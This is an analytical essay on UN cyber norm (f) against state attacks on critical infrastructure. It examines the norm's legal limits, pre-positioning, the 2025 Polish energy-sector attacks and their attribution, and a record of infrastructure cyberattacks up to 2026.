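An attacker may also not know what its target has designated as critical. The 2015 experts suggested that states voluntarily share the categories of infrastructure they consider critical, but some have little to share yet. Kiribati said in July 2026 that it was identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time. No government could plausibly claim not to know that a hospital was critical, but it might not realize that a payroll company or a cloud provider was critical until the company stopped working.

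### Whether the norm adds anything to the law

The phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" narrows the norm the most. According to Weaver, it requires an act that is attributable to a state and violates one of that state's obligations under a treaty or customary law. (Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must.) An operation that breaches no such obligation therefore cannot violate norm (f), however much damage it does.

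One objection is that the norm is circular. On this view, it forbids an attack on a power grid only if the attack is already illegal, so it adds no new duty. The experts' general statement that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" consistent with international law strengthens the objection, because the statement applies to all eleven norms.

The American proposal did not have this problem. The version that Painter gave Congress lacks the condition about legal obligations but otherwise matches the agreed norm almost word for word. The published report does not record who asked for the condition. Its summary omits the condition, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the norm is stricter than it is. Kastelic recounts that the 2013 group discussed norms derived from existing law, while the 2015 group moved international law to a separate part of its agenda. The condition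 blurs that separation by making norm (f) depend on legal obligations.

The norm's scope therefore depends on what international law forbids, and states disagree about that. Suppose one state shuts down another's largest port for a day by disabling its computers, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. Many governments would not call this a use of force. International law also prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but coercion is hard to show if the attacker made no demand. The remaining question is whether the shutdown violates sovereignty. France treats a cyber operation that produces effects on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty, whereas the United Kingdom has argued that the general principle of sovereignty does not imply a specific ban on cyber operations. The same shutdown could thus violate norm (f) on the French view but not the British one.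 In their 2025 report to the United Nations, states agreed only that operations short of force "may, depending on the circumstances" breach sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

Defenders of the norm can reply that, even if it prohibits nothing new, it singles out a class of targets and marks attacks on them as especially serious, which general rules on force and intervention do not do. It also gives governments a shared standard for judging each other. Healey and Maurer (2016) point out that a law nobody follows is not a norm in the usual sense of a collective expectation about proper behaviour, and that the UN cyber talks use the word slightly differently. A public expectation can therefore reinforce a legal duty that states might otherwise ignore.

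The 2021 commentary also encourages states to adopt policies and laws requiring "comprehensive review and oversight" of any operation that affects another country's critical infrastructure. Weaver recommends that states with offensive capabilities say publicly how they authorise the use of those capabilities. A government that did both would do more than the general rules on force and intervention require.

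The reply explains why governments cite the norm but does not refute the objection. As a prohibition, norm (f) adds nothing to a state's existing duties. Its value depends on whether naming the targets and reviewing operations in advance makes governments more cautious, which cannot be determined from the norm's text.

### The norm on emergency response teams

The experts were able to write a prohibition without a legal condition, and did so in norm (k). It protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help contain and repair the effects of cyber incidents. A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems of another state's authorised teams, and should not use its own teams for malicious international activity. The two halves depend on each other, much as the law of war protects medics on condition that they do not fight. If governments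 used response teams for hacking, others would have reason to attack them and would stop sharing information with them.

The American proposal covered only activity intended to prevent a team from responding to incidents, while the agreed norm covers harm to a team's systems whatever the attacker's purpose. The 2021 experts suggested that states publicly declare that they will not misuse their teams. They also noted that many states already classify the teams as critical infrastructure, so norm (f) may protect them as well. The general statement about lawful action still applies to norm (k), but a government accused of sabotaging a response team would struggle to defend itself by arguing that no treaty forbade it, because the norm contains no exception for lawful action.

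### Whether the norm applies only in peacetime

Neither norm (f) nor the 2021 commentary on it contains the word "peacetime", although people often describe the norm as an agreement not to attack critical infrastructure in peacetime. The Cipher Brief's *Setting Global Rules in Cyberspace*, for example, uses those words to describe what Russia, China and the United States have agreed.

The description of the norms as peacetime norms probably comes from the US government. In May 2015, a month before the experts finished, Nextgov's *State Department presents cyber norms to Congress* (2015) reported that the Obama administration was promoting a set of peacetime norms at the UN. John Kerry, then secretary of state, presented similar principles in Seoul that month as a contribution to stability "in time of peace". American officials described the experts' text the same way after it was agreed.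 In his earlier *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter* (2016), given to a Senate subcommittee in May, Painter called the agreed norms "designed for peacetime". Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, also spoke of voluntary norms for peacetime in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* (2016).

The label fitted the American strategy, under which existing law would govern cyber operations in peace and war, and voluntary norms would add to it in peacetime, when most dealings between states take place. Painter told the Senate that Russia shared the American approach to peacetime norms, so the understanding may not have been only American. But this is one participant's account, and the twenty experts did not write the limit into their text.

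They also kept the rules of war out of the list of norms, where Russia and China did not want them. According to Lewis's commentary for RUSI, the two governments accepted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction in the report's section on international law, as long as it did not say that the principles come from the law of armed conflict. By 2021 the experts could write that international humanitarian law (another name for the law of armed conflict) applies only in armed conflict, and that recalling its principles does not legitimise war.

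A state still has obligations in war, but they change. The principle of distinction requires it to attack only military objectives, and the principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A power station that supplies an army's headquarters may be a lawful target, but a working hospital normally is not. Some objects, including drinking water installations, have special protection. *Scenario 29*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, applies these rules to two wartime cyber operations that affect the quality of water used by both soldiers and civilians.

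Read literally, then, norm (f) still applies during a war but forbids only what the law of armed conflict already forbids. Under the American description, a state that shut down an enemy's hospital would break the law but not the norm. Ukraine evidently prefers the literal reading, since it told the July 2026 session that Russia's wartime cyberattacks on its energy, telecommunications and transport systems show why the norm is indispensable. At the same session, Pakistan called for critical infrastructure to be off-limits "during peace and conflict". Such a ban would go beyond existing law by protecting power stations that are now lawful targets.

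### Six cases

The table shows how the norm applies to six kinds of operation.

| Case | Does norm (f) forbid it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access held for later disruption | No | The intruder has not yet damaged or impaired anything |
| Spying on telephone networks | No | The service keeps running |
| An attack that fails | Probably not | The norm describes results, not attempts |
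| Damage that spreads unintentionally | Unclear | The meaning of "intentionally" |
| An attack in wartime | Only if it is unlawful | The state's obligations under the law of armed conflict |
| A ransomware gang that a state tolerates | Not without support from the state | "Conduct or knowingly support" |

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe as sponsored by the Chinese state. In a joint advisory of February 2024, US agencies confirmed that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies found that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage,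 and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or conflict. China has denied involvement.

The advisory described access and preparation, but no disruption to power or water supplies. Even if the intrusions broke international law, norm (f) would not cover them until someone used the access to cause damage or impair a service. This is the norm's largest gap, since it leaves out preparations for the attacks the norm is meant to prevent. Other norms come close but do not fill it. Under norm (a), states should cooperate in preventing practices that may threaten international peace, which is too general to settle much. Under norm (i), the 2021 experts suggested that states consider national measures against exploiting flaws in ICT products, including those in critical infrastructure, but this is advice about domestic policy.

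Salt Typhoon, another group that US agencies link to China, is a simpler case. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Agencies from 13 countries issued a joint advisory on the wider campaign in August 2025. The commentary lists telecommunications as an example of critical infrastructure, but phone service continued. Norm (e), on human rights, is more relevant, because the 2021 experts warned under it that arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can harm the right to privacy.

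In July 2026 China itself proposed developing the norms on critical infrastructure so that states should neither damage other countries' systems nor steal key data from them. Read literally, this would forbid much of what the United States accuses China of doing. It would also forbid a good deal of Western intelligence gathering, so agreement is unlikely.

Norm (f) does not cover a failed attack that causes no damage or impairment. If a state sends a command to open a power company's circuit breakers and an engineer blocks it, the state has tried to do what the norm forbids but has not done it. A failed attack may still impair a service indirectly, if the operator shuts its systems down to contain the intruder. National criminal laws usually have separate provisions for attempts, but the norm has no equivalent. Norm (k) is better drafted in this respect, since "activity to harm" can include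 an unsuccessful attempt. The victim of a failed attack on infrastructure could still complain that it revealed hostile intentions, which the 2015 experts expected the norms to help states assess. The corresponding sentence in the 2025 report mentions only activities, not intentions.

The word "intentionally" makes it unclear whether the norm covers unintended spread. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive code known as NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at shipping companies, drug manufacturers and hospitals. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The attackers clearly meant to cause damage in Ukraine but may not have meant to harm an American hospital. The commentary does not discuss recklessness, but it cites "cascading domestic, regional and global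 effects" as a reason for the norm, which supports holding a state responsible for foreseeable spread. That seems the better reading for code designed to spread by itself, though it is less clear how it would apply to an AI agent that attacks a target no person chose.

The attack on the satellite company Viasat shows what the legal condition means in war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems. Viasat's customers included the Ukrainian military, but the attack also cut off remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. If the network was a military objective, norm (f) would forbid the attack only if the expected civilian harm was excessive or the attack broke another rule. It is uncertain whether the operation was even an "attack" under the law of armed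 conflict, because states disagree about whether disabling a system without physical damage counts as one. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the July session that such operations can severely disable civilian infrastructure.

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025 it struck Tonga's national health information system. Suppose a gang carries out such attacks from a country whose government knows about the gang and leaves it alone as long as it targets only foreigners. The government does not conduct the attacks, and unless it helps the gang, it does not obviously support them.

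Norm (c), which says that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, does not clearly cover attacks by a gang working for itself. As Weaver explains, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state and breaches that state's obligations, and such a gang's attack meets neither condition. The 2021 commentary extends the norm to territory used by a "non-State actor" without explaining how such an actor could commit a wrongful act. The most sensible solution is to ask whether the attack would have been wrongful if a state had carried it out, though the text does not include this test.

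If norm (c) applies, its demands are moderate. A government that learns of the activity, or receives a notification in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and end it. It need not monitor everything on its networks, and can seek help if it lacks the skills. The experts added that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack came from there. Governments disagree about whether any of this is also a legal duty. Japan says it is, while Weaver found no international consensus.

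Norm (h) may be more useful to a country in Tonga's position. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure. It does not require a wrongful act, so the victim need not show that any government was involved. But states are expected only to respond, with due regard for sovereignty, and a government that protects a gang can respond without doing much.

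### A norm against pre-positioning

Lewis has proposed a new norm to close the gap that Volt Typhoon exposed. States would agree to refrain "in peacetime from placing malware" on other countries' infrastructure to disrupt it later. He argues that this would make existing commitments under the UN Charter more explicit and would be stabilising, because a sudden strike is harder to carry out without access already in place. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, since a government that discovers foreign code in its power grid during a crisis may conclude that an attack is about to begin.

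The proposed wording would miss much of what Volt Typhoon did. According to the 2024 advisory, the group rarely used malware once inside a network, relying instead on stolen passwords and administrative tools already installed there. At the July session, Brazil said the existing norms have stayed relevant because they focus on actions rather than specific technologies. A rule against malware would lose that advantage because it targets a specific technology.

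Purpose is harder to establish, because spies and saboteurs can use the same access, and a government caught inside a foreign system can say it was only spying. Investigators can sometimes infer the purpose from the target, as the US agencies did when Volt Typhoon's choice of targets made little sense as espionage. A norm that explicitly covered the equipment controlling power stations and water plants would make that inference easier, since such equipment holds few secrets a spy would want. Some doubt would remain, because military planners also study such systems without intending to attack them soon.

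States may also be unwilling to give up the option of gaining access to infrastructure networks in peacetime. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a state that wants to disrupt an enemy's infrastructure at the start of a war has to get in before the war begins. Lewis accepts that no country will renounce surprise attack and that governments could argue over the meaning of "peacetime". China is probably not the only state interested in this option. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied it.

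Lewis considers outside verification technically difficult and politically unacceptable, and sees no room for any new UN agreement on norms now. He would begin the discussion anyway, because he thinks even a principle that states often break can help create long-term stability. That is plausible, but a norm against pre-positioning would be harder to apply than norm (f), because hidden access is harder to notice than a blackout.

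## How a breach is detected, attributed and answered

Under a rule of conduct, states don't have to count one another's weapons, but after an incident someone still has to establish what happened, who did it, whether they intended it and how serious it was. The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show how hard this can be. Investigators have published an unusual amount of detail about them, and European governments have formally blamed a Russian intelligence service.

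### What norm (b) expects of the victim

Under norm (b), states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible. The 2021 UN report adds that the victim state should base its assessment on substantiated facts, and encourages it to consult the state where the activity seems to have begun. The report's examples of what to consider include technical details, scale and impact, but not the attacker's intention, although norm (f) depends on it.

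The guidance also protects the accused, since an attack's origin in a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state was responsible. Attackers usually work through other people's computers. According to ESET, a Slovak security company, one server in the Polish case was used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and the attackers had probably broken into it. A Russian connection of that kind is weak evidence that the Russian government was involved.

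The experts also wrote that accusations of wrongful acts should be substantiated, but they set no standard of proof and did not say who should see the evidence. A government can therefore cite secret intelligence that nobody else can check and claim to have met the expectation. The experts recommended that future UN work consider how to build a common understanding of attribution.

### What happened in Poland

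*Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national emergency response teams, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacks came during snowy, cold weather.

At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that required only a password. They then used factory-default passwords to reach the equipment behind those devices, and corrupted or erased the software on controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

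At the large heat plant, intruders had spent months exploring the network and stealing passwords. On 29 December they released a wiper, a program that destroys data. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started running, and a modified version failed later that day. The attackers did overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server.

The attackers also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both sites. They halted the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then locked the staff out with a password. The staff recovered quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

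The company running the smaller plant did not recognise this as an attack. Maintenance was under way, so it blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it knew about the other incidents, but it needed more than three months to confirm this. The attackers had wrecked the controller they entered through and reset other devices along their route. The plant's staff had also unknowingly destroyed evidence when they reset the turbine's controllers, which shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router's older software had preserved its records through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

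This case weakens the argument that harmful conduct, unlike capability, is visible in its effects. Everyone at the plant could see that the turbine had stopped, but not why. If the attackers had chosen only that plant, the official record might still show a contractor's error. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

### Who did it

Investigators have to connect the machines used in an attack to a group of hackers, and the group to a government. In the Polish case, specialists disagreed about which group was responsible.

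ESET, whose software had blocked the wiper, attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that researchers commonly identify with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The wiper worked much like one that ESET had linked to Sandworm in Ukraine, and the attackers spread it through the network in a similar way. Sandworm also has a history of attacking energy companies. But ESET noted that the group's earlier operations in Poland had been covert or had posed as ransomware.

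CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely overlapped with the infrastructure of a group that different security companies call Dragonfly, Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. Nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by that group before, which is a reason for some caution. CERT Polska also saw similarities between the wiper and Sandworm's tools, but considered them too general to support an attribution. A second wiper, used against the manufacturing company, did not help with attribution because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

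Both attributions could be correct. ESET attributed only the wiping stage to Sandworm, and said another group may have done the preparatory work. In 2025 it saw one group break into Ukrainian targets and hand them over to Sandworm. However, CERT Polska also found the Dragonfly-linked infrastructure in the destructive stage, which makes a simple handover less likely. ESET still named Sandworm in its later report on the period to March 2026, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a Polish news article from June.

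On 13 July 2026 the United Kingdom and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, according to the UK Government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Britain treats Centre 16 and Dragonfly as the same organisation, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. Neither the British announcement nor the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement of the same day gives evidence for that link. Russia rejects such accusations, and in June President Putin called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

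The disagreement over the group does not matter much for norm (f), because the FSB and the GRU both belong to the Russian state and Russia would be responsible in either case. Two separate lines of technical evidence lead to groups that governments or researchers connect with Russian intelligence, which makes Russian responsibility likely. The public evidence is weakest in linking the hackers to a particular agency, which matters most for sanctions and criminal charges because these name particular people and units.

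### What the attackers intended, and how serious it was

There is strong evidence that the attackers meant to destroy things and did not cause the damage by accident while spying. They demanded no ransom, installed software that kept controllers from starting, and changed settings in ways that served mainly to slow repairs. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson. At the smaller plant, the attackers explored the network for a week and connected to its controllers on Christmas Day. After stopping the turbine, they opened the plant's control interface, most likely to check the results.

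It is less clear whether the attackers wanted a blackout. When Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reported on the case, Polish officials had not explained how they judged the attackers' aim, though the wiper itself suggested a destructive purpose. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to put the farms' output at risk, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. The attackers may have misjudged this or cared more about the heat plants. Norm (f) covers intentional damage whether or not they wanted a blackout.

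Officials' accounts of the danger are hard to reconcile. In the Polish Government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that critical infrastructure was never threatened, meaning the transmission networks and whatever keeps the whole system safe. Another minister said that Poland had come "very close" to a blackout. In July the British government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, a figure that Zero Day had earlier credited to the Polish authorities. CERT Polska gives a similar figure for the large plant's heating customers, so someone may have confused heating with electricity. A prime minister calming the public in midwinter and an ally announcing sanctions also have different motives in describing the same attack.

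### The Polish case and norm (f)

The table compares the evidence with each part of the norm.

| Part of norm (f) | Evidence | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A state conducted or knowingly supported the activity | Two lines of technical evidence, and formal accusations against the FSB | Public proof that connects the hackers to an agency |
| The target was critical infrastructure | Two plants that heat homes, and farms that supply the grid | Whether each wind or solar farm counts |
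| The activity intentionally damaged it | Disabled controllers and overwritten disks | Very little |
| Or the activity impaired its service to the public | A stopped turbine, and farms beyond remote control | Whether an interruption that customers never noticed is enough |
| The activity breached international law | Harmful effects on Polish territory | Which obligation it breached |

The wiper attack on the large plant put the most people at risk, but it mostly failed, and norm (f) does not clearly cover attempts. It is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than the damage at the farms and the smaller plant.

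The legal condition is the hardest part to settle. Governments could agree on who was responsible but disagree about which law was broken. The EU statement calls on Russia to respect international law and the UN norms, but it does not name which norm or legal obligation Russia violated. On France's view of sovereignty, the harmful effects in Poland would probably be enough to establish a violation, but Britain would have to rely on another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention.

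If Russia was responsible, the attacks probably violated the norm. The damage was deliberate, and few governments would argue that international law allows one state to sabotage another's heating in peacetime. But a government that wanted to avoid that conclusion could object on several grounds.

### Seven red flags

A simpler test might leave less room for such objections. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), which came out four weeks before the attacks, proposes seven "red flags" for state-backed operations outside armed conflict:

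- causing physical harm, injury or death
- inflicting widespread psychological harm
- intervening in domestic political processes
- triggering physical disruption or destruction
- pre-positioning for civilian disruption
- preparing the military battleground
- lacking or losing control of an operation

The flags are meant for officials planning operations and for governments deciding whether to respond to one. The think tank developed them with a working group of 38 researchers and practitioners, many of them alumni of its Transatlantic Cyber Forum. The project included 34 interviews, a survey with 29 respondents and a two-day workshop with 15 members, and 26 members and other reviewers later read the draft. The list therefore reflects informed opinion from a fairly narrow circle, and no government has agreed to it. The group paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns, but its examples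 of irresponsible operations also include some against the West's rivals, such as malware in Russia's power grid and the destruction of Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

The flags avoid two weaknesses of norm (f), which requires a breach of international law and depends on what a state designates as critical. Interface points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a narrow reading of the norm might leave smaller hospitals unprotected. The flags also cover pre-positioning, which the norm does not cover. At the large Polish plant, intruders were studying industrial control systems between March and July 2025. That might have raised a flag months before any damage, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people returned in December.

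The flags do not rank operations by severity. Each carries equal weight, and the first would be raised by an operation that injured one person or one that killed a thousand. The number of flags raised does not measure severity either, because several overlap, and an operation that raised three could do less harm than one that raised a single flag.

A rule of conduct can work without a scale, though. Criminal law distinguishes theft from murder without a common unit for the two. But different people must reach the same verdict on the same facts, and the flags are untested on this point, since Interface did not have independent judges apply them to a set of past cases and compare the answers. Agreement would probably be high on deaths and explosions, and much lower on psychological harm. It would also be low on pre-positioning, since Interface concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether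 an intruder intends disruption. The flags also do not help identify the attacker, so they would not have resolved the dispute over Sandworm and Dragonfly.

### What follows a breach

Governments can respond in many ways, from repairing their networks and expelling diplomats to breaking into the attacker's systems. In the Polish case, the main public response was the announcement of 13 July, more than six months after the attacks. The EU froze the assets of nine people and four organisations and banned the nine people from travelling to its territory. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls this the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations.

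The penalties had little to do with the unit that governments blamed for the attack. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, notes that the EU did not add Centre 16 itself to its sanctions list, and it is not on the British list either. The people sanctioned included GRU officers, criminal hackers and staff of a pro-Kremlin media company. These sanctions may have been justified on other grounds, but they were an indirect penalty for the attacks on Poland. An asset freeze also has little effect on an intelligence officer who keeps no money in Europe.

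On the same day, the United States and agencies from a dozen allied countries published a technical warning that Centre 16 was searching the internet for devices with default or weak passwords. This may have been the more useful response, because the attackers had relied on such passwords in Poland, and a company can change its passwords whether or not it accepts that Russia was responsible.

Prosecutors can also bring charges. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice published an indictment charging six Russians with carrying out Sandworm attacks. An indictment makes specific allegations against named people, so outsiders can examine it more closely than a diplomatic statement. It rarely leads to a trial if the accused stay in Russia, but it makes foreign travel risky for them.

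The UN's own tools are milder. In 2021, a UN expert group proposed that states appoint diplomatic and technical contacts who could reach each other in a crisis, and a global directory of these contacts began operating in 2024. The directory could help a government ask a neighbour to shut down a server before an attack spreads. It is less useful when the victim suspects that the neighbour's intelligence service is behind the attack, although even then a direct line might prevent a misunderstanding.

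In his RUSI commentary, Lewis considers the voluntary 2025 checklist a low baseline, with minimal requirements such as acknowledging receipt of a message. A state would face no formal consequence for ignoring the checklist and could still attack a power plant after completing it.

### Why there is no inspection body

No international body checks whether states keep the norms. When Lewis dismisses outside verification, he has in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A cyber equivalent would have to investigate incidents, and the Polish case shows how much it might be able to establish.

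To investigate the attack, CERT Polska needed damaged devices, records from a mobile phone company, commercial data on internet traffic and a laboratory. A victim could give international investigators similar access, but this would show them the weak points of its energy system. The investigators could then confirm what had happened, and perhaps which group's infrastructure the attackers had used. To prove that the group worked for the FSB, they would need Russia's cooperation or other governments' secret intelligence. Russia would have no reason to cooperate, and intelligence agencies rarely share sources with a body whose staff come from rival countries.

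An international body could therefore confirm the damage more easily than it could identify the culprit. Confirming the damage would still be useful, since it might have settled whether half a million people had been at risk of losing heat or electricity. But the UN's permanent forum works by consensus, so any state that expected to be investigated could block the body's creation.

### Taking breaches to the Security Council

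Lewis suggests making greater use of the UN Security Council, because it is the only UN body whose decisions member states must carry out. He cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement in which governments restrain missile exports and share intelligence about violations. He says members have rarely broken its rules, because they agree on the danger.

The comparison shows the difficulty with his suggestion. States that already agree about a danger can police one another informally, but the governments that accuse each other of cyberattacks have no such agreement. Several of them also hold a veto in the Council, so Russia could block any resolution condemning it for the attacks on Poland, and the United States, China, Britain and France could protect themselves in the same way.

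The Council could still debate an incident publicly, because placing it on the agenda is a procedural decision that takes nine of the fifteen votes and that no member can veto. The accused state would then have to answer publicly or stay silent. The debate would give the victim a larger audience and might encourage it to publish better evidence. The Council could also act against a state that has no veto and that no veto-holding member protects.

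Even that second condition is hard to meet. For years, a panel of experts for the Security Council's North Korea sanctions committee investigated the country's thefts by hacking and other sanctions violations. The panel was one of the closest things the UN had to an independent investigator of state cyber operations. It closed after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024.

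## The record since 2015

People who argue about whether the norms have worked often use different tests. The norms might count as a success if states attacked each other less often, if their attacks did less harm, if other governments condemned breaches, or if countries defended their networks better. For each test, it is hard to show that a norm caused the change.

### What would count as success

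A fall in attacks would be the clearest sign that the norms work, but nobody knows how many attacks there are. Many stay hidden, and staff at one Polish heat plant at first blamed a contractor for what turned out to be sabotage. The number of known attacks also rises when defenders get better at finding them. Even a real decline could have causes other than the norms, because an attack on a power grid can take months to prepare, may provoke retaliation and may achieve little. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary on the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, points out that bombing gives more certain results than cyber operations usually can. If a military bombs a substation instead of hacking it, there is one less cyberattack but none of the restraint that the norms are meant to produce.

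The harm an attack does depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Damage at the large Polish heat plant was limited because security software stopped most of the destructive code, not because the attackers showed any restraint.

Condemnation is easier to observe because governments publish it. But they rarely condemn their allies, and they could condemn a cyberattack that caused a blackout even if no norm existed, by citing the UN Charter or the harm. Better defences are also visible, but companies and regulators have many reasons to improve security that are unrelated to the United Nations, mainly the threat from criminals.

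A fairer test would compare conduct the norms forbid with similar conduct they do not forbid. If norm (f) restrained governments, state sabotage of infrastructure should have become rarer relative to state spying on it. The best evidence would be a record of an official dropping a target because of the norm. Governments keep such records secret, so the lack of public examples does not show that no official has done so.

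### Attacks on infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies and used stolen passwords to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

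A year later, hackers attacked a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. This time the malware could send commands to the breakers on its own. Researchers later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have caused lasting physical damage when engineers restored the power.

Both attacks are unusually clear examples of what norm (f) prohibits, because they deliberately interrupted a public service. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but the attackers hit cities far from the front line, and it is hard to see the homes that lost power as military objectives. Other governments were slow to respond. The American indictment over Sandworm's attacks, including both blackouts, came almost five years after the first blackout.

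Governments responded faster to the attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022. The attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia within eleven weeks. Condemnation did not stop further attacks during the war. According to RUSI, the GRU's Sandworm unit coordinated power cuts in Ukraine with missile strikes later in 2022, then released destructive software to compound the damage. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million subscribers.

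Some attacks have hit countries that were not at war. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp 2026) describes how hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam in April 2025 and released water for hours before anyone noticed. The group responsible, Z-Pentest, presented itself as a group of pro-Russian activists. In December 2025 the United States and its partners said that former members of another such group had founded Z-Pentest because they were unhappy with how much the GRU paid them. If that is right, the GRU had funded the founders' earlier group, but this does not prove that it knowingly supported the attack on the dam.

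In 2026 most of the publicly reported disruption outside Ukraine was connected with the war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and NSA, 2026) reports that since March, hackers affiliated with Iran have disrupted the controllers that run industrial equipment at American water, energy and local government sites. The agencies think this escalation was probably a response to the war. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The hackers also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without its operators knowing.

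In late July hackers struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Investigators thought Iran was probably responsible and saw no sign of unsafe drinking water (SEJ news digest, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026). An official memo to the industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence of its involvement (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). Utilities in several states ran their systems by hand, and some told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). By early August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

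The campaign has since grown. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that the group CyberAv3ngers was targeting industrial systems in Britain as well as the United States. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers used for safety.

The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 is the main recent case in which the United States is the suspected cyber attacker. Much of Caracas lost power during the raid. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that President Trump credited "a certain expertise we have" and that former officials and specialists saw signs of a military cyber operation. US officials later told *The New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power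 and disrupted air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes serious physical damage to at least three substations. The officials' account makes some cyber role likely, though the public evidence does not show how much of the blackout was due to cyberattacks. Whether norm (f) forbade the cyber operation depends on whether it was lawful, and several governments condemned the whole raid as a breach of the UN Charter.

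The 2026 record of Chinese operations consists mainly of long-running intrusions. In August, American authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that had for years used hijacked internet-connected devices against power companies and federal agencies, according to court records cited by Jones (2026) in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. Like Volt Typhoon, the campaign shows that counting only blackouts would understate the danger.

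| Attack | Reported effect | Who is blamed | In war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | 225,000 customers without power for hours | Russia | During a conflict, far from the front |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Part of the city without power for about an hour | Russia | During a conflict, far from the front |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Russia | Yes |
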